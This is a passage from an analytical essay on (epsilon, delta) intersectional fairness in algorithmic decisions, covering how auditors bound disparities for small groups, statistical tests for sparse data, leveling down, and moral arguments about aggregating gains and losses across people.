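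The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows s*. Molina and Loiseau argue correctly that s* is easier to estimate than u*, because the estimate is defined even when some groups are empty and its error depends on the total sample size. But the bound requires a very precise estimate. With 2,000 people in 256 equal groups, each group has about eight members, and chance alone makes group sizes vary by about a third. The simple estimate of s* would then be far above 0.025 even if the attributes were independent. Bringing the noise below 0.009 takes roughly 13,000 people for each combination of group and prediction, at which point the auditor could measure every group's rate directly. A method that corrects for the noise would need fewer people.

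*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes Molina and Loiseau's results as computable certificates that scale to many attributes. The certificates are computable, but almost no real system would get one at ordinary values of ε.

### The census experiments

Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on the 1990 census data. Their poverty classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and they weighted the training labels so that the classifier made both predictions about equally often. From the roughly 100 sets of eight attributes in which every combination of group and prediction occurred, they chose 12 with varied values of u* and s*. The attributes included sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. They treated the full dataset as the population, so they could calculate the true values and check how well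 each method estimated them from samples of 100 to 2,000 people. They drew 20 samples of each size and set δ to 0.1.

The sum of marginal disparities from Proposition 3.1 was fairly close to u* on average, although the proposition's conditions didn't hold. It also stabilized much faster than the smoothed estimate as the sample size grew. The bound from Theorem 3.2 ended up far above both u* and the true ε*(0.1). Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective" and say their main value is to show how marginal and intersectional fairness are related.

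The good result for the sum may depend on the data. Molina and Loiseau also generated 12 artificial populations with ten yes-or-no attributes, in which each group's rate was random and unrelated to the rates of similar groups. Each marginal rate was an average over 512 groups, so all the marginal rates were close to 50% and the sum was close to zero, however large u* was. Molina and Loiseau describe this as one of the worst cases for the method and left the sum out of their plots for these populations. In the census data, the classifier presumably treated similar groups similarly. An auditor can't assume this about unknown software, and the sum has no margin of error that would reveal the problem.

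The auditor can improve the sum by combining some attributes into one. Suppose the data are too sparse to study every combination of sex, age, ethnicity and language, but sufficient to study sex with age and ethnicity with language. The auditor can then add the largest disparity among the sex-and-age groups to the largest among the ethnicity-and-language groups. For the software that favors younger women and older men, combining sex and age gives the exact answer, ln 3.

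With many attributes there are too many possible groupings to try, so Molina and Loiseau use a greedy procedure, which takes the best available step each time. It starts with every attribute separate. At each step it merges two of the current sets of attributes, choosing the merge with the smallest s* among those that leave enough data for every combination of attribute values and prediction. It stops when no such merge is possible. As the sample grows, the procedure eventually merges all the attributes, so the estimate approaches u*.

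In the census experiments, grouping improved the estimates of u* and usually reduced s*. A low minimum amount of data per combination allows more merging, but the estimates then depend on a few people. A high minimum brings the result back to the simple sum. Either way, the auditor gets an estimate of u* and still doesn't know how often U exceeds ε.

### Counting unmeasured groups as failures

There is a simpler check that makes no assumptions about independence. The auditor measures the groups that have enough data and treats every other group as if the software discriminated against it. Suppose the unmeasured groups make up a share m of the population, and comparisons between two measured groups exceed ε in a share q of all draws. Since at most 2m of draws involve an unmeasured group,

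Pr(U > ε) ≤ q + 2m

In the example with groups A, B and C, suppose the auditor measures only A and B, whose disparities are below 0.223. Then q = 0 and m = 0.01, so the tail is at most 0.02. The true figure is 0.0197, so the bound is nearly exact if the software treats the unmeasured group badly. If the software treats that group well, the check overstates the tail by at most 2m.

The auditor also has to estimate m, which is easy because it is a single proportion estimated from the whole sample. If 100 of 10,000 sampled applicants belong to unmeasured groups, m is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, so the company could claim δ = 0.024 but not 0.02. The auditor should decide which groups to leave unmeasured before looking at this sample. Otherwise, groups that happen to be underrepresented in the sample are more likely to be left out.

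Foulds and colleagues code gender, nationality and race in the Adult dataset as 16 groups, with a median size of 172. The eight smallest groups therefore have at most 1,376 members together, or 4.7% of the roughly 29,400 people in the data. Not measuring any of these eight groups would add at most 0.093 to the tail. An auditor working at δ = 0.1 could ignore them, as long as the other eight were almost free of large disparities. At δ = 0.02, the auditor would have to measure most of the people in the smaller groups too.

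Measuring a group's rate precisely enough can take hundreds or thousands of members. If every measured group's rate is within ε/2 of the overall rate, any two of them are within ε of each other. With ε = 0.223 and an overall shortlisting rate of 50%, a group's rate has to be between 44.7% and 55.3% to meet this condition. Even if the observed rate is exactly 50%, the group needs about 345 members for a 95% confidence interval to fit within this range. If the overall rate is 10%, it needs about 3,100. A sample of 10,000 applicants can include at most 28 groups of 345 or three groups of 3,100.

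The check is therefore most useful when a few large groups contain most of the population. If 10,000 applicants were split into 2,592 groups of similar size, every group would go unmeasured, so m would be 1 and the check would provide no information.

### Bounds for many groups at once

The check is reliable only if the intervals for all the measured groups are correct at the same time. If each of 28 intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a good chance that at least one is wrong. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides bounds that are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the sample is large.

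They use the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing one. The auditor draws many samples of the original size with replacement, recalculates every group's disparity in each, and records the largest error across all groups after scaling the errors for group size. A high quantile of these largest errors then sets the width of the bounds. An auditor could combine such bounds with the 2m check. If the bounds keep groups with 96% of the applicants within ε/2 of the overall rate, the company can say with about 95% confidence that its software is (ε, 0.08) fair. (Strictly, the error in estimating m lowers the confidence a little.)

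Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying a group (showing that its disparity is within a limit) from flagging it (finding evidence that its disparity is over the limit). They require all certificates to be correct simultaneously but allow a few false flags, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. For flags, they control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flagged groups that shouldn't have been flagged.

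One audit used both certification and flagging to check COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It certified, with 90% confidence, that among defendants rated high-risk, the share who reoffended was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-Americans than for white people. It also searched data on 6,781 defendants for groups whose false positive rate was at least five points above the average, using a false discovery rate of 10%. It flagged nearly every group of people under 25. When there is little data, a group usually gets neither a certificate nor a flag.

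### Tests on a group of 20

Suppose a sample of 10,000 applicants includes a group of 20. The software shortlists 7 of them (35%) and 50% of everyone else. These observed rates give a disparity of 0.357 on the shortlist and 0.262 among the rejections, both above the four-fifths benchmark. But if the group's true rate were 50%, there would still be a 13% chance that seven or fewer of its members would be shortlisted.

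Cherian and Candès's method can't certify this group of 20 people. In their examples, the bounds widen much faster for groups below 1% of the sample. The margin for a group of 20 is 25 times wider than for a group of 100, whereas ordinary sampling error would make it only about 2.2 times wider. The margin for a group of 100 is at least eight percentage points here, so for the group of 20 it is over 200 points, more than any two rates could differ by. The auditor can lower the 1% threshold, but then relies on a large-sample approximation for 20 people. The method doesn't flag the group either, because the evidence that the group's rejection rate is more than five points above average is too weak at a false discovery rate of 10% (the p-value is about 0.17).

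Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that differ in who has to prove what. Both require every group to reach a minimum level c on some measure, such as accuracy. The optimist's test presumes that the model is fair and calls it unfair only if there is good evidence that some group is below c. The pessimist's test presumes that it is unfair and calls it fair only if there is good evidence that every group is above c. If p is the observed rate in a group of n people, both tests use the interval

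p ± 1.64 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

The optimist compares c with the upper end of the interval and the pessimist with the lower end. For the group of 20, the interval runs from 17.5% to 52.5%. With c set at 40%, four-fifths of the general rate, the optimist finds nothing wrong with the software and the pessimist doesn't accept it as fair. They disagree whenever the software shortlists between 5 and 11 of the 20 people.

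In Himmelreich and colleagues' results for COMPAS data, the group with the lowest score on the optimist's test was 1,563 African-American men aged 25 to 45. On the pessimist's test it was six Native American men of the same ages. The model was right about these six 94% of the time, but with so few people the test could guarantee only 79%. A company that has to pass the pessimist's test therefore has a reason to collect more data on small groups. Under the optimist's test it could have a reason not to, because software that kept shortlisting 35% of the group would start to fail once the sample included about 245 members. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by retraining models with more and more data from the critical group, but the optimist's score tended to rise because the models usually improved as well.

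The interval is unreliable when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the software rejects all 20 people, the formula gives a margin of zero, as it would for a single rejected applicant. Ferrara and colleagues found the same fault in the standard Wald test, which divides the observed difference by its estimated standard error. For two girls under 18 in the Adult data, the Wald interval was only about one percentage point wide.

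The size-adaptive method uses the Wald test only when there are at least 30 people with each result both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Under this test, the true shortlisting rate for the group of 20 has a 95% probability of being between 18% and 57%. Since this range includes 50%, the test finds no significant disparity. The choice of prior matters for tiny groups. For the two girls, the interval ran from −19 to +49 points with the flat prior and from about −24 to +1 with a prior based on the training data.

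The next table applies each method to the group of 20. The last column gives the results that would lead to a different conclusion.

| Method | Conclusion if 7 of 20 are shortlisted | Would change with |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of marginal disparities | None, because it doesn't look at the group | No result |
| 2m check | Counts as a failure and adds 0.004 to the tail | No result |
| Cherian and Candès, certificate | Not certified | No result |
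| Cherian and Candès, flag | Not flagged | Fewer shortlisted; how many depends on the other groups |
| Optimist's test, c = 40% | Fair | 4 or fewer |
| Pessimist's test, c = 40% | Not shown to be fair | 12 or more |
| Size-adaptive test | No significant disparity | 5 or fewer, or 15 or more |

When the software selects few people, the size-adaptive test may be unable to detect any disadvantage. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this the "no-power zone". If the software shortlists less than about 16% of applicants overall, rejecting all 20 members of a group isn't statistically significant. If it shortlists 5%, a group needs at least 71 members before rejecting all of them is significant.

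Testing thousands of groups makes the problem worse. With 2,592 groups, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 130 of them if the software treated everyone equally. The Bonferroni correction, which Himmelreich and colleagues mention for groups that don't overlap, divides the 5% by the number of groups. In the example where the general shortlisting rate is 50%, the size-adaptive test would then detect a disadvantage for a group of 20 only if the software rejected all 20 members.

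*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns the size-adaptive test into a score. A group scores zero if its interval includes equal treatment. Otherwise, its score is the distance from equal treatment to the nearer end of the interval. The group of 20 scores zero if seven people are shortlisted. If four are shortlisted, the observed gap is 30 percentage points and the score is about 8. The system's overall score is the average over all groups, so a group with too little data to judge counts the same as one the software treats equally. Adding another protected attribute splits large groups into small ones, so an auditor who does this may get a better score for the same software. The same change makes the 2m check harder to pass because it increases m.

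## Practical reasons for allowing exceptions

Several practical arguments for allowing exceptions start from scarce data on small groups, which makes it impossible to verify a bound that must hold for everyone. Others concern continuous attributes, the accuracy of the software, and the cost of protecting people a company rarely encounters.

### Learning from a sample

Rothblum and Yona argue for allowing exceptions because a learning algorithm is trained on only a sample of the population. They write about metric fairness, the rule that similar people should get similar treatment, but the first part of their argument also applies to groups. Software can satisfy a rule without exceptions on the sample and still break it in the population, because the sample may include nobody from the group that the software mistreats. For example, if a group makes up one in 10,000 of the population, a sample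 of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely.

A rule with exceptions carries over from the sample to the population. Suppose a predictor breaks the rule for at most a share α of the sampled pairs. Rothblum and Yona prove that, with enough data, it very probably breaks the rule for only slightly more than α of all pairs, if each comparison also gets a little extra slack. The amount of data required grows with the inverse square of each of these two margins, so halving either margin quadruples it. The theorem doesn't help find a small group that is missing from the sample, but it holds despite the omission because a group of one in 10,000 people can appear in at most 0.02% of pairs.

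They also prove that perfect fairness can make an easy task impossible for any efficient learner. In a simplified version, each person has n yes-or-no traits, and the first trait is the correct label, so classification is trivial without a fairness rule. The metric depends on a code y, which the learner can see. Two people are at distance 0, meaning identical for the task, if they have opposite labels and a scrambling function G turns the pattern of their other differences into y. All other pairs are at distance 1, so the rule doesn't restrict how the software treats them. There are two ways to choose the code:

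1. Pick a secret pattern s and set y = G(s). Everyone then has a hidden counterpart with the opposite label, who differs in exactly the other traits that s marks. A perfectly fair classifier must treat the two alike, so its average error is one half.
2. Pick y at random from a much larger set of codes. Almost certainly no pattern produces it, so nobody has a counterpart, and the perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair.

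Under a standard assumption in cryptography, there are functions G for which no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of code apart, so an efficient learner must behave the same way with both. If it returns accurate classifiers when nobody has a counterpart, it also returns them when everybody does, which breaks the rule. A learner that never breaks the rule therefore does hardly better than a coin toss, even when nobody has a counterpart.

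Allowing exceptions removes the problem. With 30 traits, the chance that two random people are counterparts is about one in a billion, so the accurate classifier passes at any realistic α. But when counterparts exist, the relaxed rule makes the task easy by ignoring a violation that affects everybody, as in the earlier twins example.

Rothblum and Yona call these metrics "arguably contrived" and leave open whether perfect fairness is also hard to learn with natural ones. It is not hard with some metrics. Suppose people are points in a ball of radius 1, and the metric is half the straight-line distance between them. The linear predictors that Rothblum and Yona study never give two people chances that differ by more than this half-distance, so we know without any data that all such predictors are perfectly fair to everyone, including people missing from the sample.

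Most software has no such built-in limit, and samples miss small groups whatever the metric. A sample therefore can't rule out every violation, but that doesn't justify ignoring the violations it reveals. For linear predictors, Rothblum and Yona's training method would still run efficiently if the company allowed no violations among the sampled pairs it checks.

### Attributes without a natural limit

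A measure of unfairness should at least distinguish a better system from a worse one. The worst-case disparity u* can't do this for the models with normally distributed attributes that Molina and Loiseau consider, because it is infinite for all of them. A case with one attribute shows that ε*(δ) can. Suppose the attribute A and a numerical prediction Ŷ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. Among people with A = a, the prediction has mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². Comparing probability densities, the disparity between people with values a and a′ at prediction y is

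u(y, a, a′) = | (y − ρa)² − (y − ρa′)² | / (2(1 − ρ²))

Unless ρ is 0, this has no upper limit, but the random unfairness U has a simple distribution. Some algebra gives

U = |ρ| √(2 − ρ²) × |Z₁Z₂|

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The absolute value of their product exceeds 1.60 in 10% of draws and 2.98 in 2%.

| Correlation ρ | u* | ε*(0.1) | ε*(0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
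| 0.1 | infinite | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 1.06 | 1.97 |

With several attributes, the formula still holds if ρ is the correlation between the prediction and the best linear combination of the attributes. In one of Molina and Loiseau's examples, ten attributes all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and with the prediction. This gives ρ = 0.67 and ε*(0.1) = 1.34.

An auditor could instead keep u* and limit the range, since nobody is 20 standard deviations older than average. If the auditor considers only attributes and predictions within k standard deviations of the mean, the largest disparity is 2|ρ|k²/(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.1, it is 0.8 at k = 2 and 3.2 at k = 4. Any fixed cutoff ranks these models correctly, but the size of the disparity depends heavily on the cutoff. The cutoff also exempts everyone beyond it, so this rule has exceptions too.

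Molina and Loiseau mention a measure of dependence that avoids the cutoff, the HGR coefficient, which is the highest correlation between any function of the attributes and any function of the prediction. It lies between 0 and 1, and for jointly normal variables it equals |ρ|, so it ranks these models as ε*(δ) does. They reply that decision makers may find it harder to interpret. That is a fair point, since ε*(0.1) = 1.06 means concretely that in 10% of draws, one density is at least 2.9 times the other. The normal example shows only that u* is a poor way to compare such models, not that anyone should accept large disparities at the extremes.

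### The cost in accuracy

Molina and Loiseau ask whether a decision maker should "sacrifice any potential predictive performance" for a guarantee that covers every group. One reason to doubt this is that the disparities observed in small groups are partly noise. If training removes the noise along with the real disparities, predictions may get worse without anyone being treated more fairly.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests this with a training method called SAFER. An ordinary fairness penalty trains a model to reduce every observed disparity, while SAFER concentrates on the part of a disparity above a threshold for statistical significance. The main experiments compare groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label whom the model correctly identifies. They measure predictive performance by log loss, where lower is better. For each method, the table gives the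 lowest log loss among settings that at least halved the statistically significant disparity of an unconstrained model.

| Dataset | People in training data | Groups | Positive labels per group | SAFER | Ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4,522 | 228 | 4.9 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2,483 | 35 | 35.5 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 10.9 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
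| Taiwan Credit | 15,000 | 285 | 11.6 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS Coverage (health insurance) | 25,000 | 71 | 103.5 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER has its largest advantage on Adult, where the groups have the fewest positive labels. But its significance threshold is only one of its differences from the ordinary penalty. For example, it also uses close approximations of the final yes-or-no decisions instead of raw probabilities. Removing only the threshold made no difference on COMPAS, and on Adult it mattered only when the penalty was strong. Much of the advantage on Adult may therefore be unrelated to noise.

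The German Credit dataset isolates the effect better. The unconstrained model had an average of only 0.3 significant disparities among 31 groups. As the penalty increased, SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53, while a version without the significance threshold reached 0.69. Giving every applicant a 70% chance of being a good credit risk, which is the share in the data, would produce a lower loss of 0.61. But as the table shows, an ordinary penalty of suitable strength barely worsened predictions on the same dataset, so the damage came from making the penalty too strong.

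A simulation shows more directly how a penalty can fit noise. It has one large group and 34 small ones, 24 of which have a true positive rate that is 15 percentage points too low. The 12 smallest groups have only about six positive labels each in the training data. In these groups, the ordinary penalty reduced the average gap by 9.0 points in the training data but by only 3.7 points among new people. SAFER reduced it by 9.8 and 7.1 points respectively, at a similar log loss.

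### Leveling down

Removing a real disparity can also leave people worse off without helping anyone, a problem known as leveling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can narrow the gap by flagging more borderline cases among Black patients, but at some point flagging more would cause too many false alarms. It can then close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers among white patients.

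This can happen without anyone intending it. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with slightly larger models on the Adult data. They equalized three rates between men and women, one at a time, and each time the lower rate rose and the higher one fell. They explain that changing the predictions a model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such predictions, so moving both groups' rates toward the middle equalizes them with the smallest loss of accuracy.

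A worst-case bound can favor the system that is worse for everyone. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares a model whose true positive rates range from 50% to 60% across groups with one whose rates range from 65% to 95%. The disparities are 0.182 and 0.379, so only the first model meets the four-fifths benchmark of 0.223, even though its best-off and worst-off groups both do worse than the second model's. With many groups, the harm may barely affect overall accuracy because few people belong to the best-off or worst-off group.

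*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta deployed to comply with a legal settlement. The system improved the settlement's fairness metrics, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing.

Strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, can accept leveling down. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that leveling down is rarely justified in machine learning. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group and raising the groups that fall below it, without exempting any group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly combines equality with a baseline for each group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that someone still has to choose which rate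 to raise, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate.

In the three-group example, the software shortlists about half of groups A and B but only 10 of the 100 people in group C. The effect of meeting the four-fifths benchmark depends heavily on the method. The company could cut the rates for A and B to 12.5%, which would remove about 3,500 people from the shortlist without adding anyone from C. It could also raise C's rate to 40%, which would add 30 people. If the number of places is fixed, 30 other applicants would lose theirs. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes this kind of loss, which a resource limit makes unavoidable, from leveling down.

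Exempting group C would prevent the cut for A and B, but it would also remove the pressure to raise C's rate. And (ε, δ) fairness doesn't prevent leveling down between the large groups, because it limits only the disparity between their rates.

### Clients a company rarely meets

Molina and Loiseau say it would be "very limiting" for a company to guarantee fairness to groups it will almost never deal with. The reasoning is that a guarantee for every group has drawbacks, which may outweigh the small benefit of covering a group whose members almost never turn up.

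However, the number of places needed to treat a group better also depends on how many of its members apply. Raising C's rate takes 30 places out of nearly 4,800, and for a group of ten people with the same rates it would take three. A company that doesn't trust its software with unusual applicants could have a person read their applications. At δ = 0.02, the small groups that Definition 2.2 exempts make up at most about 1% of applicants, so someone would have to read at most about 100 applications out of 10,000. Human review would be expensive if most applicants belonged to tiny groups, but Definition 2.2 wouldn't exempt that many people either, unless its random draw missed them. The company could therefore easily do without the exemption in most cases where Definition 2.2 allows it.

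The main difficulty is finding out how the software treats a small group. At an overall shortlisting rate of 50%, this requires about 345 members of the group. If the group makes up one in 10,000 applicants, finding that many would take about 3.5 million applicants. Human review doesn't solve this problem, because the reviewers' fairness to a tiny group is just as hard to measure. It is therefore unreasonable to demand statistical proof of fairness for every rare group, but a company can still take precautions to protect their members.

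### Unconfirmed and confirmed disparities

These arguments combine two kinds of tolerance. A company may accept a disparity because it can't tell from the data whether the disparity is real, or it may accept one it knows is real. For example, chance could easily explain the software shortlisting only 7 people from a group of 20, but not only 10 of the 100 people in group C. If C's true rate were the overall 48%, the probability of a result this low would be less than one in a trillion.

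The software in the three-group example still passes at δ = 0.02, because δ permits even known disparities. Most of the practical arguments justify tolerating only unconfirmed disparities.

| Argument | For accepting an unconfirmed disparity | For accepting a confirmed disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a sample | Strong, because a sample can't rule out every violation | Weak, because a company can try to correct the violations it finds |
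| Continuous attributes | None | None, only a reason to compare models by a finite measure |
| Accuracy: fitting noise | Strong, because corrections may not help new people | None |
| Accuracy: leveling down | None | Some, if the only way to remove the disparity is to harm the better-off group |
| Rarely met groups | Strong, because evidence is expensive | Weak, because better treatment for a few people usually costs little |

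A disparity can exist even when a test doesn't confirm it. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a significance test detected the same gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had five positive labels, and in about 95% when it had 120. A negative result for the smaller group therefore gives almost no information about how the model treats it. This means SAFER's significance threshold can also prevent a correction that a small group needs. A less strict threshold would protect more small groups but reduce accuracy somewhat.

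*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved. The company can collect more data, combine similar groups, or adopt protections that don't depend on statistical significance. An auditor can also examine how the software makes its decisions and which features it uses. If the software deducts points for speaking a language that almost nobody outside one small group speaks, the auditor can establish, even without data on any applicants from that group, that the software disadvantages it. The company then can't defend the deduction by saying that the group is too small to measure.

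## Whether small numbers can justify a large disparity

The practical arguments give a company little reason to accept a disparity that it knows is real. A moral argument might, and Molina and Loiseau sketch one in two sentences. They say one could describe an algorithm that discriminates against 1 person in 1,000 as "fair to an extent", and that it may even be possible to compensate the few people affected. Both remarks are tentative. As a justification for using such a system, the argument needs something like these premises:

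1. Fairness comes in degrees, and a system is fairer the more people it treats equally.
2. A standard of fairness may therefore leave out a few people, whoever they are.
3. What everyone else gains outweighs what those few lose.
4. Compensation can make up for the loss.

A policy can be "fair to an extent" and still be unacceptable. An example is a school that admits every child except one, whom it turns away because of her religion.

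The example also understates how large the exception can be. An exception for one in 1,000 people covers 10 of the company's 10,000 applicants, but it would cover 300,000 people in a country of 300 million. At δ = 0.1, Definition 2.2 can also leave a larger share unprotected, 50 people in every 1,000.

### Equality with exceptions

Himmelreich and colleagues object that (ε, δ) fairness is inconsistent. They argue that a fairness metric should apply one idea of fairness throughout, whichever idea its designers choose. Differential fairness applies equality to every pair of groups, but (ε, δ) fairness applies it only to most people.

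A defender could reply that ε relaxes equality too. Under the four-fifths benchmark, for example, a system may shortlist 50% of one group and only 40% of another. If small gaps are acceptable, perhaps larger gaps are also acceptable when they affect few people.

But ε and δ differ in what they guarantee each person. A fairly low minimum wage still protects every worker, whereas a higher one that employers may ignore for one worker in 1,000 does nothing for that worker. Similarly, if the best-treated group has a shortlisting rate of 50%, ε on its own guarantees every other group at least 40%. δ removes this guarantee for some people without replacing it.

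ε can also burden one group more than others. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose keeping the difference between groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance, and raise this problem as the main criticism of their own proposal. In their example, a bank already knows that Black applicants are more likely than white applicants to be wrongly denied credit. If the bank allows a gap of five percentage points, it knows in advance that the gap will disadvantage Black applicants. A tolerance that applies to everyone can therefore work against the same group every time. It still limits that group's disadvantage to five points, whereas a δ exception sets no such limit.

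The effect of δ depends on group size, though the defender might add that δ is as neutral as ε because it doesn't name any group. At δ = 0.02, the software in the three-group example passes although it shortlists only 10% of group C. It would fail if it shortlisted 10% of group A and half of everyone else.

So the objection succeeds if (ε, δ) fairness is meant to measure equality. Molina and Loiseau could answer that it isn't, since they say they were looking for a notion of fairness that controls how many people face a large difference in treatment. Limiting that number is a consistent idea. Whether it is an acceptable idea of fairness is a moral question, which Himmelreich and colleagues deliberately leave open in their consistency requirement.

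### Who the exceptions are

Their requirement of minimal justice, that the standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups, does take a moral position. They present it as a weak form of prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.

Himmelreich and colleagues use this requirement only against size weighting, but the same reasoning applies to (ε, δ) fairness if disadvantaged people are likely to fall within the δ/2 allowance. Not all small groups are disadvantaged. Norwegian men in their forties, for example, are rare in Hungary but probably do well there. Some disadvantaged groups, such as women, are far too large to fit within the allowance.

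Intersectional groups, however, tend to be small because their members belong to several minorities. Suppose there are four independent protected attributes, each with a disadvantaged minority that makes up 20% of the population.

| Minorities a person belongs to | Number of groups | Share of population, each group | Share of population, all such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40.96% | 40.96% |
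| One | 4 | 10.24% | 40.96% |
| Two | 6 | 2.56% | 15.36% |
| Three | 4 | 0.64% | 2.56% |
| Four | 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% |

At δ = 0.02, the allowance is 1% of the population, so the only groups small enough to fit within it are those whose members belong to three or four minorities. At δ = 0.1, the allowance is 5%, and all five of these groups could lose their protection at once. The people most likely to go unprotected are therefore those whom researchers developed intersectional fairness to protect. Minimal justice counts against (ε, δ) fairness in such a population, even though ε and δ are the same for everybody.

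A company that can't prove it treats small groups fairly can still hold its software to the same standard for every group and admit that it doesn't know whether the software meets that standard for the smallest ones.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose replacing equality with sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough. The minimum level c in their optimist's and pessimist's tests expresses this idea. A company can never improve its score on these tests by making the model worse for someone, so sufficiency doesn't reward leveling down.

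The drawback of sufficiency is that it does not limit inequality above the minimum. If the minimum c is an accuracy of 70%, a model passes even if it is right 71% of the time for one group and 99% for everyone else, which means it makes mistakes about that group 29 times as often.

Someone also has to set the minimum, c. An accuracy of 70% may be fine for recommending films but far too low for diagnosing cancer. For jobs, an acceptable minimum depends partly on other people's chances, since a 10% chance of an interview is good if most applicants have a 5% chance and bad if most have 50%. In the three-group example, the software already passes if c is 10%, but if c is 40%, the company has to quadruple group C's rate. A company that can't exempt a few people could therefore ask for a minimum so low that it protects nobody.

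### Adding up gains and losses

The premise that other people's gains outweigh the losses of the few depends on adding gains and losses across people. Suppose the company raises group C's shortlisting rate from 10% to 40%, and the extra 30 places come from other applicants who are equally well qualified. Each of the 100 members of C gains 30 percentage points, and each of the other 9,900 applicants loses about 0.3 points on average. Group C gains 30 places and the other applicants lose 30, so if we judge by the total, the change makes no difference. If the 30 displaced applicants were slightly better qualified, the same method would count the change as a mistake. But if we compare individuals, each member of C has about a hundred times as much at stake as each other applicant.

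Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, usually favor adding up losses across people. Hirose's *The New Taurek Problem* describes their answer to a well-known choice between rescuing five strangers and rescuing one. They would save the five, because five deaths are a greater total loss than one.

Taurek (1977) rejects this answer in *Should the Numbers Count*. In his version, one person needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug, while five others need only a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin, so that each has an even chance of survival. He would do the same with fifty people in place of the five. He argues that each loss matters because of what it means to the person who suffers it, and nobody suffers the total. If many people each have a minor headache, none of them has a migraine. On this view, if 9,900 people each have a slightly lower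 chance of an interview, none of them suffers a large reduction.

Taurek's view gives group C only limited support. He says he is not arguing for sparing whoever would suffer most. He also thinks that people may use a drug they own to save a friend instead of five strangers, as long as they have no special obligations to the strangers. He compares losses one by one to argue that numbers don't create a duty, and he doesn't claim that there is a duty to the worst-off person instead.

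T. M. Scanlon's contractualism comes closer to such a duty. It holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people should treat one another according to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) sets out two rules for applying this test. People may object to a principle only on behalf of a single individual, so they can't add their objections together. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of one's own burden if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on somebody else. Killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because no single person's discomfort compares with his death. By the same test, a member of C who has a 10% chance has a stronger objection than an applicant who would lose 0.3 points.

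Refusing ever to add up people's claims also causes problems. If a company could correct the same mistake for either one applicant or 500 others, most people would want it to help the 500. Scanlon himself, in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, allows the number of people on each side to decide between equally strong claims. He argues that if one person's claim balances another's, ignoring a third person on one side would treat that person as if they didn't matter.

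Taurek also argues that because a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, a third party may make the same choice for him. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) asks whether some difference between the man and the third party could mean that only the third party ought to save the life. One plausible difference is that the man would lose his own arm, while the third party would lose nothing. A company that chooses among applicants resembles the third party, so even if an applicant may put his own career first, it doesn't follow that the company may do so for him.

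In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends limited aggregation, a position between Taurek's and the consequentialists'. It allows adding claims together only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Enough people with broken legs might outweigh one person with a broken back, for example, but no number of people with headaches could. If we judge by people's chances, the other applicants' losses of 0.3 points are probably too small to count against a gain of 30 points, so limited aggregation favors group C. If we judge by the result, 30 people lose an interview and 30 others gain one. These claims are equally strong and equally numerous, so limited aggregation favors neither side.

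None of these views leads to Definition 2.2. A consequentialist would want to know how much each person in the tail loses, but δ measures only how often the disparity exceeds ε. Someone willing to trade a few people's losses for others' gains still needs a different calculation to tell whether the trade is worthwhile.

### A lottery and a fixed rule

A system that discriminates against 1 person in 1,000 can spread the harm across many people or concentrate it on one. Suppose the same 1,000 equally qualified people apply for something in each of many rounds, and the system wrongly turns down one of them each time. It could pick that person by lottery in each round, or it could always turn down the same person. In the table, each applicant is a separate group and ε is 0.223.

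| | Lottery | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly rejected per round | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of rejection per round | 0.1% for everyone | 100% for one person, 0 for the rest |
| Expected rejections per person in 100 rounds | 0.1 | 100 for one person, 0 for the rest |
| Tail under Definition 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail under the variant that compares groups with the average | 0 | 0.001 |

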